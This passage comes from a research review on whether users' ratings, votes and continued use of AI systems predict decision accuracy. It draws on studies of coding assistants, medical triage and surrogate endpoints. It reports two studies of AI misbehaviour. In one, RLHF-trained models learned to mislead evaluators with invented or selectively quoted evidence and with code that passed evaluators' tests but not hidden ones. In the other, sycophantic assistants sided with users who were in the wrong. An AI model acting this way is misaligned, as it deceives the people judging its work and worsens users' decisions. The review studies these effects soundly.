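Among the 87 people who misjudged their first score and then received this feedback, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues describe the feedback as highly effective, but the comparison leaves out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. People chosen because they guessed badly once will usually guess better the next time, even without feedback. To find out how much of the improvement came from feedback, the researchers would have needed to compare these 87 with people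 who also misjudged their first score but got no feedback.

The same problem affects another of their results. After the feedback, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underrated themselves and rose, though not significantly, from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that feedback made the first group overconfident or put them off the AI. But people who underrate their score have often had a lucky set of questions, and those who overrate it an unlucky one. Both groups ended up near the average for all participants, 57%, as they would if only their luck had changed. Overall, accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly between people who received feedback and people who did not.

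Feedback also barely changed stated trust, which was 3.00 out of 5 before and 3.02 after. Participants had just seen the AI fail on two of four questions, but they had also seen their own mistakes, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

A larger study, *Designing Against Deskilling* (September 2026), found no clear benefit from another kind of feedback, meant to help people monitor their own thinking. It divided 704 people into five groups. One had no AI, one had AI only, and the others received this metacognitive feedback, a reward for effort, or both. Everyone predicted their score on a final test of six questions.

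On average, people in every group did better than they had predicted, by 0.93 questions without AI, 0.53 with AI only and 0.60 with metacognitive feedback. These differences were not significant. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so a typical prediction missed by more, between 1.7 and 1.9 questions in every group. This range is calculated from the averages and the spread of the errors, which was similar in all the groups. Feedback also did not significantly improve how well people's confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones.

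These participants underestimated their scores, while those in the LSAT study overestimated theirs by 3.5 questions out of 20. Subtracting a standard amount from every self-estimate therefore wouldn't work. The correction would depend on the task, and finding it would require testing people's accuracy, which the self-estimate was meant to replace.

Even feedback after every decision may not be enough. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* received it and still made avoidable mistakes when their trust in the AI was very high or very low.

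None of these experiments gave people the comparison they would need to judge how much the AI helped them. Software could provide it by recording a doctor's answer to each case before and after showing the AI's advice. Once the correct answers were known, it could tell the doctor, for example, that they had been right in 130 of the past 200 cases before seeing the advice and in 142 after. Doctors might take less care over their first answers if they knew advice was coming, so the figures would need an occasional check against cases decided without the AI.

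## Preferences among language-model assistants, stated and revealed

Developers of language-model assistants rarely learn whether users made the right decision, but they can see which suggestions users accept and whether they come back. Economists often trust such choices, called revealed preferences, more than questionnaire answers, because people who choose badly usually bear the consequences. But treating a popular assistant as a helpful one assumes that users can tell which option serves them better. With an assistant that answers questions, this usually means noticing when an answer is wrong.

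### What a choice can show

In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) model people who make mistakes about their own preferences. In their example, Alice chooses among three routes, and one time in ten she mistakes the second-best route for the best. If an app hides the second-best route, she always picks the best. Mistakes in this model are random, so even without the app Alice chooses the best route most of the time. But an assistant's errors may mislead most people in the same direction, and collecting more choices would then only measure the shared mistake more precisely.

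People also sometimes follow advice they think is bad. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* was a small 2025 study of chatbots that gave advice on computer security. One of the chatbots gave bad advice, such as switching off the screen lock. Of nine participants who reported little trust in their chatbot, five ignored its advice and four followed it anyway, so anyone judging by actions alone would count those four as satisfied users.

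Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

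When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the helpful assistant had no reliable advantage. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who can't spot an error may therefore choose a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Arguing for the truth made an assistant more persuasive to participants who were very confident in their first answer, perhaps because they knew enough to judge the argument.

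### From ratings to continued use

Researchers and developers use several measures of preference, which run roughly from stated to revealed.

| Measure | What the user does | What the user can know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores the assistant | How using it felt |
| Side-by-side vote | Picks the better of two answers | How the answers compare on a quick reading |
| Accepted suggestion or copied code | Puts the AI's text into their own work | Whether it looks right |
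| Code that stays in the program | Leaves it there | Whether it runs |
| Continued use | Returns with another task | Whether earlier answers proved right, if they ever found out |

A vote is close to a stated preference because the voter loses nothing by choosing badly. The answer to "Would you use this again?" is also a stated preference, although the question is about a future choice. Measures taken later, such as continued use, allow users more time to discover mistakes, so they should predict performance better when mistakes come to light. However, people may keep using an assistant out of habit or because their employer has paid for it.

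### Programmers and the code they accept

Programming is useful for comparing these measures because tests can show whether code works. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 243 people in the United States who wrote Python in an online editor. Four-fifths were computer science students, and most of the others worked in software or AI. After a practice task, each had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible, such as writing a small algorithm, rearranging a data table or finishing a partly written program.

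One group of 39 people worked without AI. Three groups had autocomplete, which suggested code they could accept by pressing a key. Four groups had a chat window from which they could copy code. The autocomplete groups used versions of GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Code Llama (7b and 34b), with one model per group. The chat groups used chat versions of the same three models, plus GPT-4o. Each group with AI had about 25 to 35 people. The AI couldn't see the task description, so people had to explain what they wanted.

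Mozannar and colleagues measured how long people took to complete a task and how many tasks they completed. A task counted as completed if the person's code passed a set of hidden tests. Afterwards, people rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table combines the autocomplete and chat groups for time and helpfulness.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
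|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| Code Llama 34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds shorter | – | not given | 6.9 |

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Only GPT-3.5 reduced this time by a statistically significant amount (p = .04). No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed, which averaged 3.6. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short for a difference to appear.

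GPT-3.5 ranked first on acceptance, copying and rated helpfulness, followed by the smaller Code Llama and then the larger one. GPT-3.5 also saved the most time, but the larger Code Llama saved much more than the smaller one. In the chat groups, people with the larger version completed tasks about 23% faster, with a plausible range from 3% to 39%.

The paper's conclusion that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance is too strong. Of the three models, programmers preferred the one they worked fastest with, and only the other two were ranked in the wrong order. The difference in acceptance between those two could also be due to chance (p = .19). Still, a developer who replaced the smaller Code Llama with the larger one would have saved users over a minute per task but seen no improvement in acceptance, copying or ratings.

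Users had reasons to dislike the larger model. More than half of the comments about its autocomplete complained that suggestions ignored the context, compared with about a third for the other two models. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language, and one turned into text that wasn't code. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Users could easily see these faults, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken with another model.

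Ratings also favoured chat over autocomplete by a wide margin, although people performed about equally well with both. GPT-4o got the highest rating but saved no more time than GPT-3.5. The GPT-4o comparison is less reliable because the researchers added that group later instead of randomly assigning people to it along with the others.

Acceptance became more informative when Mozannar and colleagues also examined whether programmers kept the accepted code and whether they had requested it. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. After 15, 30 and 60 seconds, more of the accepted code remained in the program with GPT-3.5 and the larger Code Llama than with the smaller Code Llama, which matches the time savings. Programmers also seemed to accept requested suggestions more often from the larger Code Llama than from the smaller one. The larger model's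 low overall acceptance may therefore partly reflect irritation at unprompted suggestions.

Participants' ratings of their own success, from 1 to 20, matched their performance better than their ratings of the AI's helpfulness did. With autocomplete, the success ratings averaged 6.5 for the smaller Code Llama, 8.0 for the larger one and 9.1 for GPT-3.5. With chat, the corresponding averages were 7.4, 8.0 and 9.3. People without AI averaged 7.6, slightly above both groups using the smaller Code Llama, which had saved them no time. The paper does not test these differences, and this was only one of several questions, so the match could be luck. But participants could run their code and submit it for testing, and from this they learned more about their own success than about the AI's contribution.

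Standard coding tests, run on the three models alone, ranked them correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. In chat, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on one test, but people using GPT-3.5 were only about 8% faster than those using Code Llama, a difference that could be due to chance.

All these models are now old, and acceptance rates are less relevant to newer assistants that can write a whole program from one request, because users no longer approve code a few lines at a time. The study is better evidence of how preference measures can fail than of which current assistant helps programmers most.

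### Training a model to win approval

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Companies have used such votes to compare, advertise and train their models. To train an assistant from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant so that its answers get high predicted scores.

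Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two training signals, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

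Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the code. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the passage and the AI's argument. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

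| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

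Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column measures overreliance, using questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Readers made the final choice between two answers, so they and the AI formed a human-AI decision team. With the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, team accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer choosing between the two versions by approval would have released the one that led people to worse decisions.

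The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators had not become careless. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's attempt.

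When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval, not from training itself. The result also means that a measure that once predicted quality may stop predicting it after developers train a model to score well on it.

The readers' three-minute limit probably made the result worse, because the passages had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too many to read carefully in that time. Even before the training, the readers were wrong about 40% of the time. People with more time might resist the trained model better, but Chatbot Arena's voters are mostly untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison. The models were also much smaller than leading assistants, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in newer systems.

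### Assistants that take the user's side

An assistant can also please people by agreeing with them, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

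Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with an AI. The researchers had set up the AI either to endorse or to disapprove of what the person had done.

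On seven-point scales, people who chatted with the approving AI rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies about 0.5 points higher in quality, trusted it about 0.4 points more and were about 0.6 points more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

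The imagined disputes are the clearest evidence of worse judgement, because people's opinions could be compared with the forum's verdict. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some participants may have been right to refuse an apology. People tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the experiments had no neutral assistant and can't show how much of the gap came from people liking approval and how much from disliking criticism.

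Cheng and colleagues say people preferred the approving AI, but no participant chose between the two. Each participant saw only one kind of reply and said how likely they were to come back. The experiments did not test revealed preference, which would mean finding out whether participants actually returned, and whether they kept returning after their refusal to apologise had lost them a friend.

In one experiment, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. Awareness of flattery may not protect people either, since users already know that assistants flatter them, according to Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author (Stanford University, 2026). Flattery also works on factual questions, where it was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion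 in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Medical decisions and factual searches

A randomised trial in Germany shows that a popular kind of assistant can fail to improve a practical decision. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people without medical training each read a patient's description of their own symptoms and decided whether the patient needed emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment or only self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and decided again.

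Participants' accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's. Poor medical knowledge in language models is unlikely to fully explain the difference. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models on such decisions, compared with 47% to 62% for people without medical training. Participants in the trial read prepared results instead of chatting, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT to explain its advice or give a definite recommendation. A live conversation might have helped or misled them more.

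About 63% of the participants already used language models at least occasionally, while only 7% used symptom apps. Judging usefulness by usage would have led to recommending the wrong tool for this decision. The comparison is unfair to users, though, because people use language models for many other purposes and most had never tried a symptom app. In Kopka and colleagues' interviews with 24 people, attitudes instead favored the symptom app Ada. Some found it trustworthy because it drew on medical knowledge, and some worried about the general data behind ChatGPT. These stated attitudes may have been a better guide here than habitual use.

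In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people looked up facts with a chatbot. As in the face-matching study, higher stated trust went with higher accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong. People who said they were more familiar with the topic also did worse when the first answer was wrong.

### How far apart two assistants have to be

Votes and ratings can still separate a poor assistant from a good one, because a poor one makes obvious mistakes. Before Wen and colleagues trained their reading model on approval, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. In the programming study, all the preference measures favoured GPT-3.5 over both Code Llama models, which did much worse on standard coding tests.

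A simple calculation shows why votes become less useful as assistants get closer in accuracy. Suppose voters compare two assistants whose errors are independent. When exactly one answer is right, voters recognise it with probability *d*. In all other cases they vote for whichever answer they find more appealing, and the more accurate assistant wins a share *s* of those votes. If *x* is the share of questions that only the more accurate assistant gets right, and *y* the share that only the other gets right, then

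share of votes for the more accurate assistant = *d* × *x* + (1 − *d* × (*x* + *y*)) × *s*.

The table shows how appealing the less accurate assistant must be to win as many votes as the more accurate one, assuming voters recognise the right answer half the time.

| Accuracy of the better assistant | Accuracy of the other | Votes on appeal that the other needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 68% |
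| 90% | 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 98% | 96% | 50.5% |

An assistant that is right only 40% of the time would need to be far more appealing than its rival in other ways to get more votes. But one that is right 96% of the time could get more votes than one that is right 98% of the time if its answers were formatted slightly better. A million votes would measure people's preference between those last two assistants very precisely, but wouldn't show which was more accurate.

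The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the gap between the assistants. If voters recognised the right answer only a tenth of the time, the assistant with 40% accuracy would need 53% of the votes cast on appeal alone to tie with the one with 90%. Votes can therefore identify a bad assistant on easy questions but may fail to on specialist ones, unless the voters are specialists or have time to check the answers. The problem largely disappears when the choice depends only on taste, such as which of two birthday poems to send, because there is no error for the voter to miss.

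## Whether a questionnaire can stand in for a test of accuracy

A developer who compares designs with a questionnaire alone is relying on an argument like this:

1. Designs with higher ratings lead people to rely on the AI more.
2. Designs that lead people to rely on the AI more produce more accurate decisions.
3. Therefore, designs with higher ratings produce more accurate decisions.

Stated trust tends to rise with reliance, though weakly, and more reliance raises accuracy when the AI is good enough. Together, these tendencies don't imply that people who report more trust decide more accurately.

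### Two positive correlations and a negative one

Suppose a company has three designs for presenting the same AI, which answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

| Design | Average trust (1 to 5) | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 3 | 68 | 6 | 74 | 82 |
| C | 2 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 76 |

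Across these designs, trust correlates with reliance at 0.5, and reliance correlates with accuracy at 0.5, so both premises are true. But trust correlates with accuracy at −0.5, and a buyer who went by trust would choose design A, which leads to the worst decisions.

If *x* is the correlation between trust and reliance, and *y* the correlation between reliance and accuracy, then the correlation between trust and accuracy can be anywhere between

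*xy* − √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *y*²)) and *xy* + √((1 − *x*²)(1 − *y*²)).

When *x* and *y* are both 0.5, the limits are 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The blog post *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* explains the two terms in the formula. Reliance predicts part of the variation in trust and part of the variation in accuracy, and these parts contribute *xy*. The variation that reliance doesn't predict in trust may also be related to the variation it doesn't predict in accuracy, positively or negatively, and the square root is the most that this can add or subtract.

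People may follow an AI because they trust it, or because they have checked its answer and found it right. If people who trust it more check less, trust and accuracy can each be positively correlated with reliance even though they are negatively correlated with each other. *When is correlation transitive*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that two factors correlated with a third are often correlated with each other when the third is a link in a causal chain between them, but not when it is an effect of both.

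The third correlation must be positive only if *x*² + *y*² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.7 fall just short of this, while two of 0.9 mean the third is at least 0.62. In the student task of Spillner and colleagues, the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.25. Even if reliance and accuracy correlated at 0.5, the correlation between trust and accuracy could be anything from −0.71 to 0.96.

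A known mistake in statistics education is to assume that if A correlates with B, and B with C, then A must correlate with C. In *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues describe their work with 279 university students as the first empirical study of this mistake.

### Markers that stand in for health

Medical researchers face the same problem. Learning whether a drug prolongs life can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is a successful example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that patients notice no immediate benefit from lowering high blood pressure, but that trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes. A trial of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

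Other markers have misled researchers badly. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 1,727 patients whose extra beats had responded to one of three drugs and who were then randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients who took two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo. These drugs had suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate, so the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

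In an extreme case that statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, yet the treatment harms them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of cause and effect, a stricter setting than correlation. So even when trust causes reliance and reliance causes better decisions, a design that raises trust may still fail to improve decisions, because it may also affect them in other ways.

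Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Patients whose surrogate has followed the same course should have the same rate of the true outcome, whichever treatment they received. Applied to AI advice, people who report equal trust should decide equally well whichever design they use. The invented example of Ana, Ben and Chloe fails this test. Ben with design A and Ana with design B both rated their trust at 3, but Ben got 16 decisions right and Ana got 12. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. A questionnaire could fall short of it and still be useful, but somebody would have to show how far short it falls.

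### When patients and treatments give different answers

Medical statisticians also separate person-level from design-level prediction. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, ask first whether patients with a better marker have better outcomes, and then whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second question requires many randomised trials, because each treatment comparison supplies only one data point.

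They compare two markers used in breast cancer: whether drug treatment before surgery has left no detectable invasive cancer, and how long patients live without the disease returning.

| Marker | Outcome it should predict | Link across patients | Link across trials (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or other setbacks | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 (12 trials) |
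| Time without disease | Length of life | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 (8 trials) |

Patients with no cancer left at surgery had setbacks at less than half the rate of the others. Yet a treatment's effect on the share of such patients barely predicted its effect on survival without setbacks. With only 12 trials, the true *R*², the share of the variation in one effect that the other predicts, could plausibly be as high as 0.25. Buyse and colleagues quote Fleming and DeMets's maxim that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," meaning that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being able to stand in for it.

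They give three reasons why the two levels can disagree. First, a treatment may affect survival directly, as when it is toxic. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, design B's confident wording would be the direct effect. Second, some patients have milder disease, which improves both the marker and the outcome whatever the treatment. Chloe's knowledge of food would play a similar role. Third, doctors may treat a patient more aggressively after a poor result on the marker. People who distrust an AI may likewise examine its advice more closely, so low trust can itself lead to better decisions.

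A marker can also become less predictive over time. In ten trials of treatments for advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without the disease getting worse almost perfectly predicted its effect on how long they lived overall (*R*² = 0.98). In a later analysis of 22 trials, *R*² had fallen to 0.46. Buyse and colleagues relate the decline to the growing number of treatments available once the disease has progressed. A questionnaire that predicted good decisions with the simulated AIs of 2020 might predict them poorly with a language model that argues for its answers.

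In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) show how to examine this risk when one earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome and a new study measured only the surrogate. They generate many possible relationships between surrogate and outcome that differ by a limited amount from the one in the earlier study, calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome under each, and see how often it is harmful.

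A developer could roughly estimate by hand how a new design will affect accuracy, using trust ratings from a questionnaire. Suppose an earlier test found that each extra point of trust went with two more percentage points of accuracy, and the new design raises average trust by half a point. The predicted gain is one percentage point. But if the new design also makes people check less, so that they are 1.5 percentage points less accurate than before at any given level of trust, accuracy will fall by half a percentage point, and the developer could not tell this from the questionnaire.

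### An aid that nobody uses

The best argument for ratings is that an aid can't improve decisions if people won't use it. Suppose one design adds 4 percentage points to accuracy when people use it, but they use it for only half of their cases, so the average gain is 2 points. Another design adds only 3 points, but people use it for 90% of their cases, so the average gain is 2.7 points. The second design improves accuracy more overall, but an experiment that made everyone use the aid would have favoured the first.

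The calculation assumes that people use the aid on random cases. If they know when they need help, the first design may be worth more. For example, if it adds 6 points on the harder half of the cases and 2 on the easier half, using it only on the harder half would raise accuracy by an average of 3 points across all cases. If a design lowers accuracy, however, wider adoption increases the harm.

Ratings seem better suited to predicting use than accuracy, because people presumably know better what they would like to use than how many mistakes they would make. But ratings don't reliably predict use. Higher stated trust was associated with more use in Patton's simulated warehouse, but not among the Army aviators or the interviewed students. The video annotators in Xu and colleagues' study changed their opinion of the AI after returning to manual work, so a forecast of their continued use would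 have depended on when they were asked.

Accountability can make people reluctant to use an AI, however pleasant it is. A reader's comment on the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* gives the example of a radiologist who must answer for a wrong diagnosis. It may be rational for the radiologist to avoid an AI that gives no reasons, even if it is more accurate than most experts. The reader argues that explanations could increase the use of such tools even if the explanations made decisions worse. This is an opinion, not a finding, but the two designs above show that wider use could be worth the loss in decision quality.

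An employer who cares about adoption can also measure it by letting staff try an aid for a few weeks and recording how often they open it. The argument from adoption is much weaker where staff have to use the aid, as they might in a hospital. Dislike may still matter there, because people can open a tool and ignore what it shows them.

### What researchers measure now

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings and measured behaviour. Nine measured trust, eight asked people how confident they were in their decisions, and four asked how well they understood the AI. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. Studies that don't report underreliance may show that a design makes people reject more wrong advice without showing how much right advice they also reject.

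These studies are probably better than average on this point. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and excluded studies without a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so their figures can't show how often researchers use ratings alone. In medicine, *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, 17% of which used a surrogate as their main outcome. Only a third of those trials discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

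Even behavioural measures with the same name may be calculated differently. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 40. A person had already reached the same wrong answer in 4 of the 10, and switches to the AI's wrong answer in 3 more. Their first answer differs from the AI's in 15 of the 40 cases. Dividing their 7 wrong final answers by the AI's 10 errors gives an overreliance rate of 70%. A formula in the appendix to the review counts only the 3 switches and divides them by all 15 disagreements, which gives 20%. Anyone who compares overreliance between two papers has to check which calculation each one used.

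Only about five of the 22 studies reported how much the AI's advice changed accuracy compared with having no advice. However, most of the studies had participants answer before and after seeing the advice, so the first answers can serve as a rough baseline. The choice of participants is a more serious limit. Twenty of the studies used crowd workers or other people without special expertise, and by the reviewers' count, 45% set tasks that did not match what the participants knew.

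### What to record

An evaluation should have the intended users make the real decision, because a proxy task can reverse which design people prefer. It should report their accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and compare both figures with the accuracy of people working without AI. It should also report users' ratings alongside these figures. The results below are invented for the two designs in the adoption example and assume an AI that is right 70% of the time.

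| | No AI | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 70% | 53% | 38% |
| Correct overall, if always used | 70% | 74% | 73% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Share of cases in which people choose to use it | – | 50% | 90% |
| Correct overall, with voluntary use | 70% | 72% | 72.7% |

The first design is better for an employer who requires staff to use the aid. If use is voluntary and all mistakes matter equally, the second is better by 0.7 points. But the second design leads people to accept many more of the AI's errors, and if mistakes in those cases did even an eighth more harm than other mistakes, the first would be better again. Trust ratings alone would have favoured the second design in every situation. Together with the other rows, they help explain why people use it more.

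Jessica Hullman, the computer scientist who wrote *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, criticises studies of explanations for measuring "upstream" outcomes, such as whether people find an explanation intuitive, without defining the decision it should improve. With Guo and Ustun, she proposes that researchers first calculate a benchmark: how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. If 80% of borrowers repay their loans, a lender who approves everyone is right 80% of the time. If the best possible use of the applicants' records would raise this to 82%, no explanation of those records can add more than two percentage points, and an experiment that finds no benefit is weak evidence against the explanation.

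Accuracy can also be the wrong goal. Another reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the department treats women badly, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse by the AI's standard, although she may have made it for good reasons. Hullman accepts that explanations can be valuable when researchers have defined the decision badly. In such cases, asking people what they were trying to achieve may reveal goals that an accuracy score does not measure.

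### How many people, and how many designs

Studies can easily be too small to show whether ratings predict accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

people, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a correlation of 0.2, artanh *r* is 0.2027 and the answer is 194. That is the correlation between the scores as measured. If 0.2 is the true correlation, and the trust questionnaire and the accuracy score have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, chance variation will shrink the observed figure to about 0.13, and the study will need nearly 490 people.

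The studies in the review had an average of 309 participants. A single analysis of 309 people is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.16. But if researchers divide those people among four designs, they can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.31 within each group.

The same formula gives the number of designs needed to test whether average ratings predict accuracy across designs. Researchers would need about 29 designs to detect a correlation of 0.5, and 194 to detect one of 0.2. Testing two designs directly takes far less work. Detecting a difference between 70% and 74% accuracy takes roughly 2,000 decisions with each design, which 100 people could supply by making 20 each. Researchers would need more decisions if people differ a lot in ability, and fewer if everyone tries both designs. Proving that a questionnaire can replace such tests would be worthwhile only for someone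 who planned to use it on many later designs, and by then the link between ratings and accuracy might have weakened, as it did for the marker in bowel cancer.
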